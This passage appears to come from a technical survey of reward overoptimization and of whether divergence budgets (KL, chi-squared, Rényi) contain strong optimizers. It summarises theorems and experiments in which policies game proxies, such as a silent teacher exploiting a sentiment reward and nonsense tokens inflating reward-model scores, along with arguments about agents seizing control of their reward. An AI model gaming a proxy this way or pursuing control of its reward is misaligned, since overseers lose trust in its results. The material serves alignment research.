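The first inequality in the KL derivation also shows why no optimizer can beat the tilted policy's average proxy score without a larger KL. When f is β times the proxy score, where β is the strength of the tilt, every policy's average f is at most its KL plus ln E₀[exp(f)]. The logarithm is the same for every policy, and only the tilted policy reaches the bound.

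This ceiling limits one way an optimizer can be stronger, which is by searching more efficiently. Khalaf and colleagues describe a version of best-of-n that comes very close to the ceiling by setting the number of draws to one plus a Poisson random variable. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same proxy reward. A better search method could gain almost nothing over it at a fixed KL, although algorithms such as PPO may use far more KL for the same gain.

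However, the most harmful policy at the same KL as the tilted policy is one that tilts towards low values of the true objective, and training on the proxy would not normally lead there. But even some policies that score as well as the reference policy on the proxy are much worse than the tilted one. The earlier example with a useless response, a good one and an exploit shows this (proxy scores 0, 1 and 1.2; true values 0, 1 and 0.5). The second and third policies in the table are both 0.32 nats from the reference policy.

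| Policy | Useless | Good | Exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Tilted | 3% | 37% | 60% | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Inefficient | 38% | 3% | 59% | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Both optimized policies choose the exploit about equally often. The tilted policy avoids useless responses, because the proxy rates those correctly. The inefficient policy gives up good responses for no gain in proxy score. So at a fixed KL, an optimizer that is better at raising the proxy may well do less harm. The KL bound holds for both policies. The proxy's error has a range of 0.7 here, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.28, and the inefficient policy loses 0.18.

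### Divergence between state visits

A limit on the KL for each action can still allow a large total divergence when a policy takes many actions. The KL between two policies' complete sequences of states and actions is the sum of the KLs at each step, averaged over the states that the new policy reaches. A limit of 0.01 nats per action therefore allows up to 10 nats over 1,000 actions.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure divergence between occupancy measures instead, so the states that a policy reaches count as well as its actions. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Any policy then satisfies

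true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for has variance 1 − r², which limits how far its average can move.

With r = 0.8, for example, a proxy gain of one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the bound guarantees only that any true loss is at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the highest guarantee possible at a given divergence falls as the correlation falls, despite the 1/r factor in the bound.

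A developer can estimate the correlation by scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour both ways. This takes far fewer true judgements than checking a tail, but a sample can still miss a rare state with a very large error. The theorem also requires the new policy to do only things that the reference policy sometimes does.

For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but the gain guaranteed by the bound never rises above zero. Following the bound in that task would prevent harm but also block the improvement. They also prove that penalties on the divergence between action probabilities cannot give a comparable guarantee, for essentially any choice of divergence and scaling. Their blood glucose simulation shows why. A policy that is only slightly more likely to give less insulin at each step can still lead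 to typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of divergence are equivalent.

The experiments used five environments. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes, and a policy trained without restriction learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage some decisions would cause. In glucose control, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In the fourth environment, a language model was trained against a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true objective. In a small grid world, a robot that was supposed to water tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered.

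Occupancy measures are too large to compare directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They then derived a penalty from its output. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on state-action visits |
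|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Penalizing visits made the largest difference in glucose control and the grid world, where early actions affect later states. For the language model, the two penalties performed almost equally well. The results probably overstate how well every penalty works, because choosing the best strength required the true reward, which a developer would not have. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalties on visits worked over a wider range of strengths. They trained with PPO throughout, so the experiments do not test whether a divergence limit carries over to another optimizer. The theorem covers other optimizers, but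 only for the actual divergence, and a network's estimate of it can miss a few rare states with very large ratios.

### Limits set by information about the proxy's errors

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derive a bound that ignores changes unrelated to the errors, which KL counts. They consider an analyst who computes many noisy estimates from a dataset and reports one after looking at them. If the noise in each estimate is sub-Gaussian with scale s, the reported estimate exceeds the true value by at most s·√(2I) on average, where I is the mutual information between the choice and the noise, a measure of how much the choice depends on the noise.

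If the analyst chooses which estimate to report before seeing the data, I is zero and the report has no bias. If the analyst reports the largest of 1,000 estimates with independent normal noise and equal true values, I is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the bias is at most 3.7s. Picking at random from the top ten, which is a quantilizer with q = 0.01, lowers I to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and the bound to 3.0s.

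For a policy, the estimates are proxy scores and the choice is a response. If the reference policy does not depend on the noise in the proxy, the policy uses at most as much information about that noise as its average KL from the reference policy. It can use much less, because a change of style may add several nats of KL without using any information about the noise.

The bound depends on the assumption that the proxy's errors are noise that would average out over new datasets. It does not cover errors that recur on new data, such as a reward model overrating long answers because most annotators do. A developer can train several reward models on separate data to see how much they disagree, but this does not reveal errors they all share. Measuring the information used would mean repeating the whole training process on many datasets.

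Aouad and colleagues ask how much true reward a set of human comparisons can support. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant, and the reference policy chooses among those without any knowledge of their rewards. Developers collect M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen in advance. Any policy within K nats of the reference policy then gains at most

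σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part follows from the KL derivation above, with the true reward replacing the error. For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so their expected reward stays at the average. An optimizer can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of N normal variables grows only like σ·√(2 ln N).

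With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4 nats and the gain is at most 3.6σ, however large the KL budget is. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by about 5%. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to ln(pM) whatever the optimizer, since a smaller budget gives up possible gains and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The theorem limits how much the true objective can gain, but not how far it can fall. In the model, the ideal proxy for a response is its expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing that proxy never lowers the true reward on average. The theory therefore predicts a plateau once K passes the limit set by the data. A real reward model can fall short of this ideal, and the theorem does not determine where the true objective would then start to fall.

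To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true objective. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws, and did the same with tilting. They then fitted the peak reward as a linear function of √(ln M). The fit explained almost the same share of the variance for both methods.

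| Proxy size (parameters) | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 4 billion | 97.2% | 97.0% |

Even with random errors in about a third of the comparisons, the fits for the two smaller proxies were between 94.7% and 96.3%. Growth proportional to √M or M fitted far worse, but for the smallest proxy the data could not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. The agreement is about how the peak's height depends on the amount of data, and does not show that the two methods peak at the same KL. Both methods chose from the same 8,192 responses per prompt, so neither could find a behaviour too rare to appear among them, whereas PPO could in principle.

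The model's assumptions are hard to verify, though developers can check whether true rewards look normally distributed in a sample. Independence is implausible because similar responses tend to have similar rewards, and reward models rely on this to generalize. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how far comparisons for one prompt help with another, so a developer could not easily turn ln(pM) into a definite number of nats.

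### Learned simulators

When the proxy is success in a learned simulator, the errors are in the simulator's predictions of what happens next, and they can build up over a task. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bound the damage using two quantities. The first, ε_m, is the simulator's average prediction error on states that the data-collecting policy visits. The second, ε_π, is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and the data-collecting policy's in any state. Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 to 1. The true return is at least the simulated return minus

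2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ),

where r is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight.

The bound holds for any optimizer but is very loose. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε_m = ε_π = 0.01, it subtracts 598, although no policy can earn more than 100. Most of the 598 comes from a term that is divided by (1 − γ)² because an early error can affect everything that follows.

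The first quantity is fairly easy to check, since the simulator's error on held-out data estimates ε_m. The second is a maximum over all states, which no sample can establish. In practice, Janner and colleagues measure the KL between the policies and convert it with a standard inequality. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 this way, the KL must be at most 0.0002 nats in every state.

*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) objects that bounds of this type keep the policy close to the old one even when the simulator is almost perfect. In the example above, the bound still subtracts 400 when ε_m is zero. The formula does not account for how well the simulator predicts the outcomes of new behaviour.

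Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic. They extend it to short simulated runs that branch off from real states, but taken literally, the extended bound is best at a length of zero, which means not using the simulator at all. So they measured how the simulator's error grew in practice. They trained it on one policy's data, continued to optimize the policy, and tested the simulator on each resulting policy. The error rose with KL from the original policy, but more slowly when the simulator had more training data. With this measured rate in place of the worst case, the bound can justify short simulated runs.

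However, the measured rate comes from policies that one optimizer produced. A stronger optimizer might find the simulator's weak points sooner, and the error would then grow faster with KL than measured. The measured rate gives developers a more useful bound, but they would have to measure it again for each new optimizer.

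## Theoretical cases where a divergence budget does not contain a strong optimizer

The KL bound assumes that the proxy's errors have light tails, and it measures distance from the reference policy. If the errors have heavy tails, or the reference policy only approximates the behaviour the developer trusts, a small KL budget can include policies the developer would never accept.

Whether a harmful policy exists within a budget depends on the proxy, the reference policy and the environment, and the optimizer also affects whether training finds it. Suppose a developer trains with a weak optimizer up to 10 nats and sees no harm. The developer has learned that this optimizer does not find a harmful policy within 10 nats, but little about whether one exists, so a stronger optimizer might still find one.

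### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the reference policy, policies within any KL budget, however small, can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score.

The proof constructs the policy by raising the total probability of all responses that score above some threshold t and otherwise following the reference policy. Suppose, for example, that the proxy's error is unrelated to the true value and exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average error is then 1.5 overall and 1.5t among responses with errors above t. The new policy raises the total probability of those responses from 1/t³ to 1/√t.

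| Threshold t | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 150 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.034 | 1,500 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 0.0045 | 15,000 |

The KL is again roughly p·ln(p/q), where q is the old probability and p is the new one. From the first row to the last, p falls by a factor of 100 while the logarithm only doubles, so the KL shrinks even as the error grows. If the errors are normally distributed instead, ln(1/q) grows like t²/2, and the same construction requires more KL as t increases.

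The true value does not change in this example, because the policy selects responses by their error alone. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic" because optimization achieves nothing, even if no disaster occurs. They also prove that if the true value has a light tail, a small KL keeps its average close to that of the reference policy. This protection is lost if the true value has a heavy tail on the downside, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the paper, notes that the true value could then fall without limit.

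The construction also works for language models. A reward model scores only the finished text, so a language model can reproduce the reweighting exactly through its token probabilities.

### Whether training would find these policies

An optimizer that learns from samples would struggle to find the policies in the table. Even in the first row, the responses that matter have a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy, so a run that drew ten million responses from that policy would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one.

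With the same errors and no differences in true value, best-of-1,000 raises the average error by about 12 points at a KL of 5.9 nats. The policy in the last row raises it by 15,000 points at less than a thousandth of that KL. A developer who calibrated a KL budget with best-of-n would see only the modest error.

A commenter on the forum version objected that training would have to sample the extreme responses to learn them, so developers could catch them as outliers. The post had said it might be impossible to distinguish such a policy from the reference policy by watching its actions, and its author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author still worried about future training methods that make a model pursue the reward even in situations it never encountered in training, or that are too opaque for people to spot the outliers.

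Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to keep increasing both the proxy score and the KL than to end at such a policy. If so, the true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average proxy score is very large, giving up some quality to make the exploits more extreme raises the score more than exploiting less often would. A strong optimizer under a fixed cap would therefore probably let quality drop back to about where it started. This argument is informal, and the theorem does not cover it.

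### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for the chat texts. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

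Sampling gives little information about very rare responses, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored only about two points above ordinary text, and its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points. For these reward models, the construction in the proof would therefore gain very little reward for the KL it uses.

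This is good evidence that the two models did not have the problem among the sequences that search could reach. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and other proxies may behave differently. The forum version mentions physics simulators, where exploits often produce values thousands of times above normal, and an agent rewarded for wealth, which might do best by taking a tiny chance of hacking its bank account.

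Overoptimization can also occur when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty gains true value without limit as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true objective fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors are not independent of true value in practice. Zero average error at every level of true value would not prevent overoptimization. For example, if the proxy makes large errors on ordinary responses and none on excellent ones, selecting for ever higher scores mostly picks ordinary responses with large positive errors.

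### Budgets that penalise large density ratios

A density-ratio cap would contain the policies in the table. With a cap of 1,000, the average error cannot exceed 15. A chi-squared budget would also work because the errors have finite variance, and a budget of 100 would limit the rise to 8.7 points. Another remedy is to bound the reward, but this can create a new flaw in the proxy. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

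Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend this approach to the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and very high orders approach the logarithm of the largest density ratio. They prove that a budget of any order above 1 limits the average proxy score when the probability of exceeding t falls like exp(−t^θ), even if θ is below 1, which makes the tail heavy. The theorem does not cover the 1/t³ tail in the example, which is heavier, but the chi-squared bound does.

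Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens in training, using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. A stronger reward model served as the true objective. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. When they trained on these altered scores with a KL penalty, the true objective rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

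Raising scores to a power in this way does not change their ranking, so best-of-n would choose the same responses. A developer who used best-of-n to find the peak would get the same answer for every power and could not use it to predict the collapse under GRPO.

In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from the policy exploiting a reward model. The policy sent token sequences directly to the reward model and learned meaningless patterns that scored abnormally high. Scores from a separate reward model, which evaluated the decoded text, rose and then fell under a KL penalty but plateaued under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give abnormally high scores to meaningless patterns.

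These experiments support Rényi penalties less strongly than the theorem does. All runs used the same penalty weight, and at a given weight a higher order penalises the same policy at least as heavily. The Rényi runs may therefore have avoided the decline partly because their policies moved less. All runs also used GRPO, so they do not show whether a Rényi budget has the same peak for another optimizer.

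### A reference policy that imitates people

Developers usually obtain a reference policy by training a model to imitate people. They may trust the people, but they measure KL from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference can make the budget fail even if the imitator is as good as theory allows.

A divergence budget can fail partly because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which ensures that two points close to a third are fairly close to each other. Suppose a person never deletes a certain database, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1% because it has not seen enough to rule it out. The KL from the imitator to the person's behaviour is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy that deletes the database 10% of the time is 0.14 nats from the imitator, but its KL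 from the person is infinite.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every way of behaving that a computer program could describe. It gives each program a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights on a record of what the person it imitates did. Its behaviour is the weighted average of the behaviours the programs describe.

An added instruction can make any program that fits the record switch, once a certain event has happened, to behaviour that nearly maximizes some utility function. If the event has never happened, the altered program has made exactly the same predictions as the original, so it has less weight only because it is longer. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the altered programs together keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

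When the event happens, the imitator gives the maximizing behaviour a probability of at least 2^-Δ, so a policy that always follows this behaviour is at most Δ·ln 2 nats from the imitator. Here Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the utility function, the event and one number used in the search for a good policy, plus a small fixed amount of code. If Δ were 100, the KL divergence would be at most about 69 nats over the agent's whole remaining life.

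In the earlier comparison of a small and a large model, the better-informed model put more probability on the exploit. Here the probability comes from ignorance, but more data barely helps. A longer record rules out events that have now happened as triggers, but simple events that have never happened remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

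The theorem shows that a policy with near-maximal utility exists within the budget. This is dangerous if two further assumptions hold. The first is that near-maximal utility requires unacceptable behaviour, such as an agent taking control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for this assumption. The second is that the optimizer is capable enough to recognise such a strategy and wait for a suitable event.

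Replacing KL with another divergence does not always help. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only utility-maximizing actions can gain probability, even if the reference policy imitates a person perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference policy.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument on a language model. A policy based on Mixtral, an open model, played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. The proxy was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The policy was built so that its total KL from Mixtral in each conversation could not exceed a budget, which the researchers raised gradually during PPO training to 10 or 20 nats.

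With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing in return, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the spacing change, and the teacher produced the silence only part of the time. Most of the KL came from the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue.

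A language model that judged pairs of transcripts preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average KL per token was lower.

A divergence of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do what the reference policy does about once in 22,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the 10-nat policy is more than 10 nats from the human behaviour that Mixtral imitates. The experiment does not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, because silence would be simple under any reward.

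The researchers ran the 10-nat experiment four times and discarded one run as insufficiently optimized because its policy earned much less reward than the others. All four runs used the same proxy, reference policy and budget. A developer who calibrated the budget on the weak run alone could easily have overestimated how safe 10 nats was.

A reader of a forum post about the paper suggested measuring KL divergence on high-level summaries of a text as well as on its tokens, since a conversation full of silence would look unusual in summary. The reader noted that someone would need to test whether unusual summaries also have low probability.

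### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, the pessimistic imitator, which comes from earlier work on imitation. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

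If the correct hypothesis is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so a policy that stays within a KL budget from the imitator also stays within that budget from the person, whichever optimizer produced it. The developer can make it very likely that the set contains the correct hypothesis by setting the plausibility threshold low enough, but a larger set means more requests for help. Those requests become rarer over time, and the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

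Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open question. A group of separately trained models might come closer, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, because every model could miss the same possibility. Staying close to human behaviour may also prevent an agent from doing much better than people.

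In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead propose an agent that believes a very large negative reward is possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it has a history of high rewards, the agent becomes wary of new schemes that might lead to that loss, and a safe mentor takes over whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold. They prove that the optimizing policy never brings about a simple event before a mentor has done so, which addresses the unprecedented events that the earlier theorem relies on. They also prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero.

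### A capable optimizer with a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with an optimizer that knows how its environment works. A designer gives it a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. The optimizer is assumed to find the policy with the highest expected proxy score, and no budget limits its choice.

They compare the agent's true value with two others. The first is the highest value an agent could achieve without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of skilfully pursuing a goal unrelated to those preferences, which they expect to be much worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two. Marklund, Infanger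 and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later replaced the first value with that of deploying no agent, and the second with that of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true objective that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) · D.

Here a is the highest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with probability close to the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. The factor 1/a appears because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to identify many alternative safe outcomes.

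With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for the unrelated goal, and *a* equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A developer could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, because describing one outcome of a coding agent's work could take terabytes. But D depends on how much information it takes to find any safe outcome, which could be far less than it takes to describe one fully. The theorem does not determine how large D is in practice.

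The theorem also assumes that the true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, whereas reward models generalize between similar cases. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be too demanding, because an agent that cannot reach one outcome in a group probably cannot reach the others.

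They then show that a limited agent can do some good with very little information. They measure capability by a number λ, which they call optimization pressure. The agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ · (average proxy score) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. The solution is a tilted policy again, with whole policies in place of responses. For small λ, the true value changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy value and true value across the starting policies. A proxy with a positive covariance therefore gives some benefit under light pressure, even if maximizing it outright would be catastrophic.

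In this definition, λ plays the same role as the total step size ht in the earlier step-count example, so it can represent running one method for longer. It does not represent a better search method, a larger model or a new tool. At every λ, the agent knows its environment perfectly and solves its problem exactly.

The theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, proves that some proxy and some λ above zero improve on the uninformed policies if some of those policies are truly better than others. It gives no way to find that λ and does not show that the same value suits another proxy or environment. Any distribution that includes a policy outside P₀ has infinite KL, so even unlimited pressure leads to catastrophe only if the catastrophic policy is among the best uninformed ones. It would be if all policies looked equally good to an agent that knew nothing, which Marklund and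 colleagues expect to be common in the settings they have in mind.

The paper describes KL penalties and early stopping as practical ways to limit capability, since both can restrict how much an agent learns about its environment. It offers this interpretation without proof. It also leaves open when a system is safe if developers stop its training early and deploy it with fixed parameters.

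## Experiments with different algorithms on the same proxy

A theorem can prove that a harmful policy lies within a budget, but finding out whether two real algorithms go wrong at the same budget requires an experiment. The most informative experiments run several algorithms on the same proxy from the same starting policy and record the true objective throughout.

### A gold reward model in place of people

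To avoid the cost of human judgements, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter language model already trained to imitate human answers to a wide range of instructions. They optimized it against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, using no KL penalty in the main PPO runs.

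The results fit two formulas. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting policy is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for PPO.

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly the damage from optimization builds up. Both can differ between methods and proxies. In the PPO runs, the same α fit every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later with larger proxies.

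Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails at very small KL. The other PPO formulas they tried either fitted worse when extended to larger KL or needed an extra coefficient.

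Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at ln d = α/β − 1 for PPO. Best-of-n loses all its gain at 4 times the KL of its peak and PPO at 7.4 times, so PPO has a wider margin for error relative to its peak. The table uses invented coefficients (α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for PPO) to show how differently the same KL budget can affect the two methods.

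| KL (nats) | Gain with best-of-n | Gain with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.29 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, while PPO peaks at 55 nats with a gain of 1.48. Stopping PPO at the best-of-n peak would lose more than a third of that gain. If a developer found 16 nats acceptable for PPO and allowed best-of-n the same budget, best-of-n would produce no gain.

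The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues give an example that uses a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored far higher than "A sponge" but the gold model scored at −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A budget that works well on average can therefore be bad for a particular prompt.

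### PPO and best-of-n compared

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gain and to do the same damage. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n always draws from the starting policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

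This also makes PPO much more sensitive to a misjudged budget. If KL grows with the square of the step count, d grows in proportion to the step count. Under the PPO formula, a run twice as long as the best one then keeps only 61% of the peak gain, whatever the coefficients. In the invented example, best-of-n peaks at about n = 147, and doubling n reduces the gain by less than 1%. The gain would fall to zero at about 24 million draws per prompt.

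When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves for PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike than when they plotted it against KL. The curves still differed in that PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, and later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n did. The single law that Aouad and colleagues give for both best-of-n and tilting does not conflict with these differences, since they did not test it on PPO.

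Within PPO, by contrast, a KL budget carried over between penalty weights. Gao and colleagues varied the weight of a KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the run level off earlier, much like early stopping. A KL budget also nearly carried over between two policy sizes. A proxy-score budget would not have carried over between penalty weights, because the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably raising the gold score. Two runs with different penalties stopped at the same proxy score would have been at different points on the gold curve.

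Proxy score was therefore the better unit when the algorithm changed, and KL was better when only the penalty changed. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may be sensitive to PPO's settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO itself also restrains how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the growth of KL from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues do not know why this seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

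Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements as they go. Gao and colleagues extend their PPO formula to k rounds of this, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances d add up across rounds. The formula becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k), which puts the peak at k times the distance, or k² times the KL. With two rounds, the best KL budget would be four times as large. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to break down when the rounds become very short.

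They attribute the eventual fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. They advise against extrapolating the curves to systems that could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their own models were too weak to do.

### Converting a number of draws into nats

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n with the standard expression log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound, so using the exact KL would widen the gap between best-of-n and PPO.

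The correction is probably small for long texts. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response is more likely than one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. At n = 60,000 the same δ gives a bound of 7.2 nats, so the bound is only useful there if every response is much less likely. A short answer such as "A sponge" could easily be too likely for that.

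Ties in the proxy score can cause a larger error. They are rare with a reward model but common with a test suite, which may only pass or fail each response. Suppose one exploit passes the tests, every other response fails, and the exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Best-of-6,931 then has an even chance of returning the exploit. The standard expression gives 7.8 nats, but the true KL is 3.9, because best-of-n picks at random among failing responses and so doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the other responses all had different scores, best-of-n would also favour the higher-scoring ones, and the true KL would be 7.83 nats, almost exactly the value the expression gives.

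The difference could mislead someone who calibrates with best-of-n and then trains with a gradient method. If they found that exploits make up half of responses at 7.8 nats and used that as a budget, a tilted policy within it could produce the exploit about 89% of the time.

### Training directly on preference pairs

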